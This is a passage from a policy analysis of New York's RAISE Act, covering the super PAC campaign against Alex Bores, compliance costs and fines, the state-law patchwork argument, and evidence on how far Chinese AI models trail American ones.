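Asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". His comment, as Axios reported it, did not mention China or the RAISE Act. Vlasto did not celebrate, and Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss.

Bores said that his opponents had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had instead learned how ready people were to push back. He also called them oligarchs and linked them to Trump. He had made this argument for most of the campaign, and like theirs, it was about who was paying and why. In their closing messages, neither side discussed whether the law would slow American developers.

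The network still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described it as a $140 million network, but Citation Needed counts only about $81 million raised by its super PACs. The higher figure may include pledges or money held by the network's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

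Citation Needed found that the network had spent $37.6 million on 50 races by December 2026. The network spent $29.4 million supporting candidates, with nearly two-thirds of that going to Republicans. It spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing Bores, the only candidate it had spent money against.

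## Would the law slow American developers and help Chinese ones?

The amended law could help Chinese developers only if American ones lost money or time because of it. Moffatt and Vlasto did not estimate either loss, so the example below uses assumed figures.

### What compliance costs

The law's main duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a developer just over that level employs ten people full time to write the framework and transparency reports, summarize internal risks every three months and handle incidents. If each person costs the company $500,000 a year, the total is $5 million, or 1% of revenue. With 50 people, it would be 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million, so their share would be much smaller.

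Even the lower guess probably overstates what New York adds. The major developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, and California has required nearly the same documents since January 2026. New York's law still adds some work. In New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview from May, Bores said that the law goes beyond California's SB 53 by requiring more detailed disclosures and safety plans.

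The fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which the main duties apply. The original bill's maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, which were 10% and 30% of its threshold for spending on training compute. The comparison is rough because one threshold measures revenue and the other measures spending, but the original fine would have hurt a startup with high training costs and few customers far more.

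Time matters more than money in a race. A developer must publish its transparency report by the day it releases the model. If staff can write the report while colleagues are still testing, the law adds no delay. If the report takes two weeks longer than the testing, each model comes out two weeks late. These delays don't accumulate as long as the researchers start on the next model in the meantime, so the tenth model is also two weeks late. The researchers can also use the finished model in their own work before its release.

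The original bill's ban on releasing dangerous models could have caused a much longer delay, perhaps several months, while a developer worked to reduce the risk. Nobody can estimate the delay reliably because the bill's standard was so vague.

### The patchwork argument at its strongest

The best version of the patchwork argument concerns the combined effect of state laws, even if no single law is expensive. Developers generally release one model to the whole country, so the strictest rule in any large state can govern the release everywhere. Each legislature can add a provision that looks cheap on its own and change it the next year, so a company that starts training a model today cannot know which rules will apply when the model is ready.

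New York's sponsors gave up on annual outside audits, but in July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The companies will have to pay for audits anyway. A lobbyist could fairly conclude that companies gain very little from a compromise with one state when another can impose the requirement it dropped.

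The laws overlap heavily, which weakens the argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes in its *Notes* a single reference for AI company staff that covers the California, New York and Illinois laws and the European Union's code of practice. A framework written for California should need only modest changes for New York, because Hochul matched the two texts closely. Adding up the full cost of each law would count much of the same work three times.

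A company can also meet the laws' differing requirements all at once. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as the RAISE Act requires, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Compliance would be much harder if one state required what another banned, but there is no known conflict of that kind between SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even if Congress overrode every state law, companies that sell in Europe would still have to follow European rules.

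The patchwork argument is a reasonable case for a national law, especially if more states follow Illinois in adding their own duties, but it is not yet evidence that the RAISE Act would help Chinese developers.

### American progress under California's law

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it could only have slowed companies in 2026 through their preparations to comply. SB 53 is a partial test because it has imposed similar duties on the same leading companies for eleven months.

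American progress sped up during those months. In November OpenAI released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

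The sevenfold figure is based on pretraining loss, which, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, misses everything a model learns in later training. Most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from that later training. The sample of text was also small. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the jump happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up quickly. If so, the figure exaggerates the change in the industry as a whole.

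Other evidence points to faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. It found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, well before SB 53 existed. At Anthropic, AI models are now speeding up research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's investigation as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

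None of this proves that SB 53 had no effect, since progress might have been even faster without it. There is no good comparison group to test this, because SB 53 covers all the leading American developers. Companies also release models weeks or months apart, so a two-week delay would be indistinguishable from normal variation. But the record is evidence against a large slowdown. Anyone who claims there was one has to argue that an already dramatic acceleration would have been far greater without a California reporting law.

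Like the amended RAISE Act, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, so its effects in 2026 are evidence about the amended law's approach, not the original bill's.

The companies' own scientists are discussing much stronger limits. OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to help developers agree on when to slow down, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with that company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the OpenAI scientist's proposal as a commitment by each company not to pass a given level of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a commitment could delay a company by months. Yet OpenAI's president is one of the main funders of a super PAC that attacked a reporting law for slowing American progress.

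### How far behind Chinese models are

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period was American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives a similar figure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

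p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then converts ability into a score on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

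DeepSeek's own results made its model look only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it settled on its tests before it saw the results.

The gap looks much narrower when estimated in percent. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Even if all these figures are right, they can mislead, because the size of a percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics exam and GPT-5.5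 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Developers release models at irregular intervals, so an estimate of the gap in months depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers trend lines, the method CAISI used for its general figure of eight months.

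The gap also moved during 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some analysts thought it could cut the American lead to weeks, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. But British and American government testers found it well below the leading models at hacking tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026), in the South Korean press report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. In November Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may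 fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months.

### How much slowing it would take

If the American lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, a one-time delay of two weeks would cut the lead to about six and a half months. To lose the whole lead within a year, American developers would have to progress 58% more slowly (seven months divided by twelve). If the lead were four months, they would have to progress 33% more slowly. Publishing frameworks and filing incident reports seem unlikely to slow them by anything close to that much.

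Even a delay of a few weeks could matter if the first country to build a certain kind of AI gains a lasting advantage, because those weeks could decide which country is first. This is the best argument for worrying about short delays, but it applies equally to anything else that delays American companies by a few weeks, including many things unrelated to state law.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress, which is doubtful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers build with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or training on American models. If American developers release models later, Chinese developers have to wait longer to copy them. This would slow Chinese developers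 somewhat too, so the American lead would shrink by less than calculated.

### What drives the gap

Experts on both sides usually start with compute. In his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, David Feith, a former White House and State Department official, called it the likely deciding factor. He said that the best chips from the American company Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that Huawei would make only about 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Wang puts total American compute at about seven times China's. Feith was arguing for tighter export controls, which gave him reason to stress the gap, but he also noted that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described the chip shortage as their main constraint.

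Smuggling offsets part of China's chip shortage. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centers. The staff time that the RAISE Act takes up is tiny by comparison.

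The shortage has pushed Chinese developers to use their resources more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts did not think this was the only explanation for their progress. Chinese models are often cheap to use. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

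China is strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download. DW (2026) describes these as the Chinese industry's answer to American limits on chips. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI also puts the best open-weight models from any country four months behind.

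The original bill came closest to justifying the claim about China through its release ban, which would have burdened open models most, as the AI Alliance warned. If American companies had stopped publishing large open models, many users would probably have switched to Chinese ones. The amended law dropped the ban, which removed that problem.

### Whether the law reaches Chinese developers

The amended law does not exempt Chinese companies, but its thresholds may leave most of them out. The first threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it used all of them on every token, it would cross the threshold after about 6 trillion tokens. But many large models use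 only a small part of their parameters on each token. If Kimi K3 used 100 billion per token, it would need about 170 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, so its size alone doesn't determine whether the law covers it.

Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, so either would have the full duties if it trained a large enough model and offered it in New York. A smaller company such as Moonshot might have only the basic duties, for which New York cannot seek penalties. Even where New York can seek a fine, collecting it from a company with no offices or assets in the United States would be difficult.

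The law probably burdens American companies more than Chinese ones. A threshold based on compute covers the developers with the most compute, and those are American. A Chinese developer that builds a similarly capable model with less compute could stay below the threshold. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, and it would apply equally to a national law that used the same one.

The original bill, which is the version Leading the Future attacked, partly dealt with this. Its distillation clause could apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and US agencies accuse the six Chinese companies of distillation, so the bill could have covered some Chinese models that the amended law leaves out. The clause would not have stopped anyone from copying an American model, and the main duties still applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier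 models.

### Export controls and China's own rules

One of Bores's two replies about China is that most people who use the China argument oppose export controls. The Trump administration is an example. By Feith's account, it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in December 2025, the same month Trump signed an order against state AI laws in the name of winning the race. Chinese buyers had received none of the chips by April, but if compute decides the race, that approval put more at risk than a reporting law could.

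The reply applies less clearly to Leading the Future's funders. OpenAI, whose president is one of them, asked the White House in March 2025 to keep strict limits on chip exports to China, though its president may not share that position. Feith himself sees no conflict between export controls and light regulation at home, and someone who supports both can make the China argument without contradiction. Opposing export controls would be a reason to doubt how much a funder worries about China, but that funder could still be right that the RAISE Act slows American developers.

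His other reply is that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. He is right about public chatbots. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities, so Trump was wrong to suggest that Chinese companies need no approval. New York does not review models before release and has no rules on their political content.

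But the Chinese measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, while New York's law covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train and study a powerful model without the checks that apply to a public chatbot. China's example shows that developers can improve quickly while a government inspects their products, but not that Chinese developers face the same duties in the research where a race to the frontier would take place.
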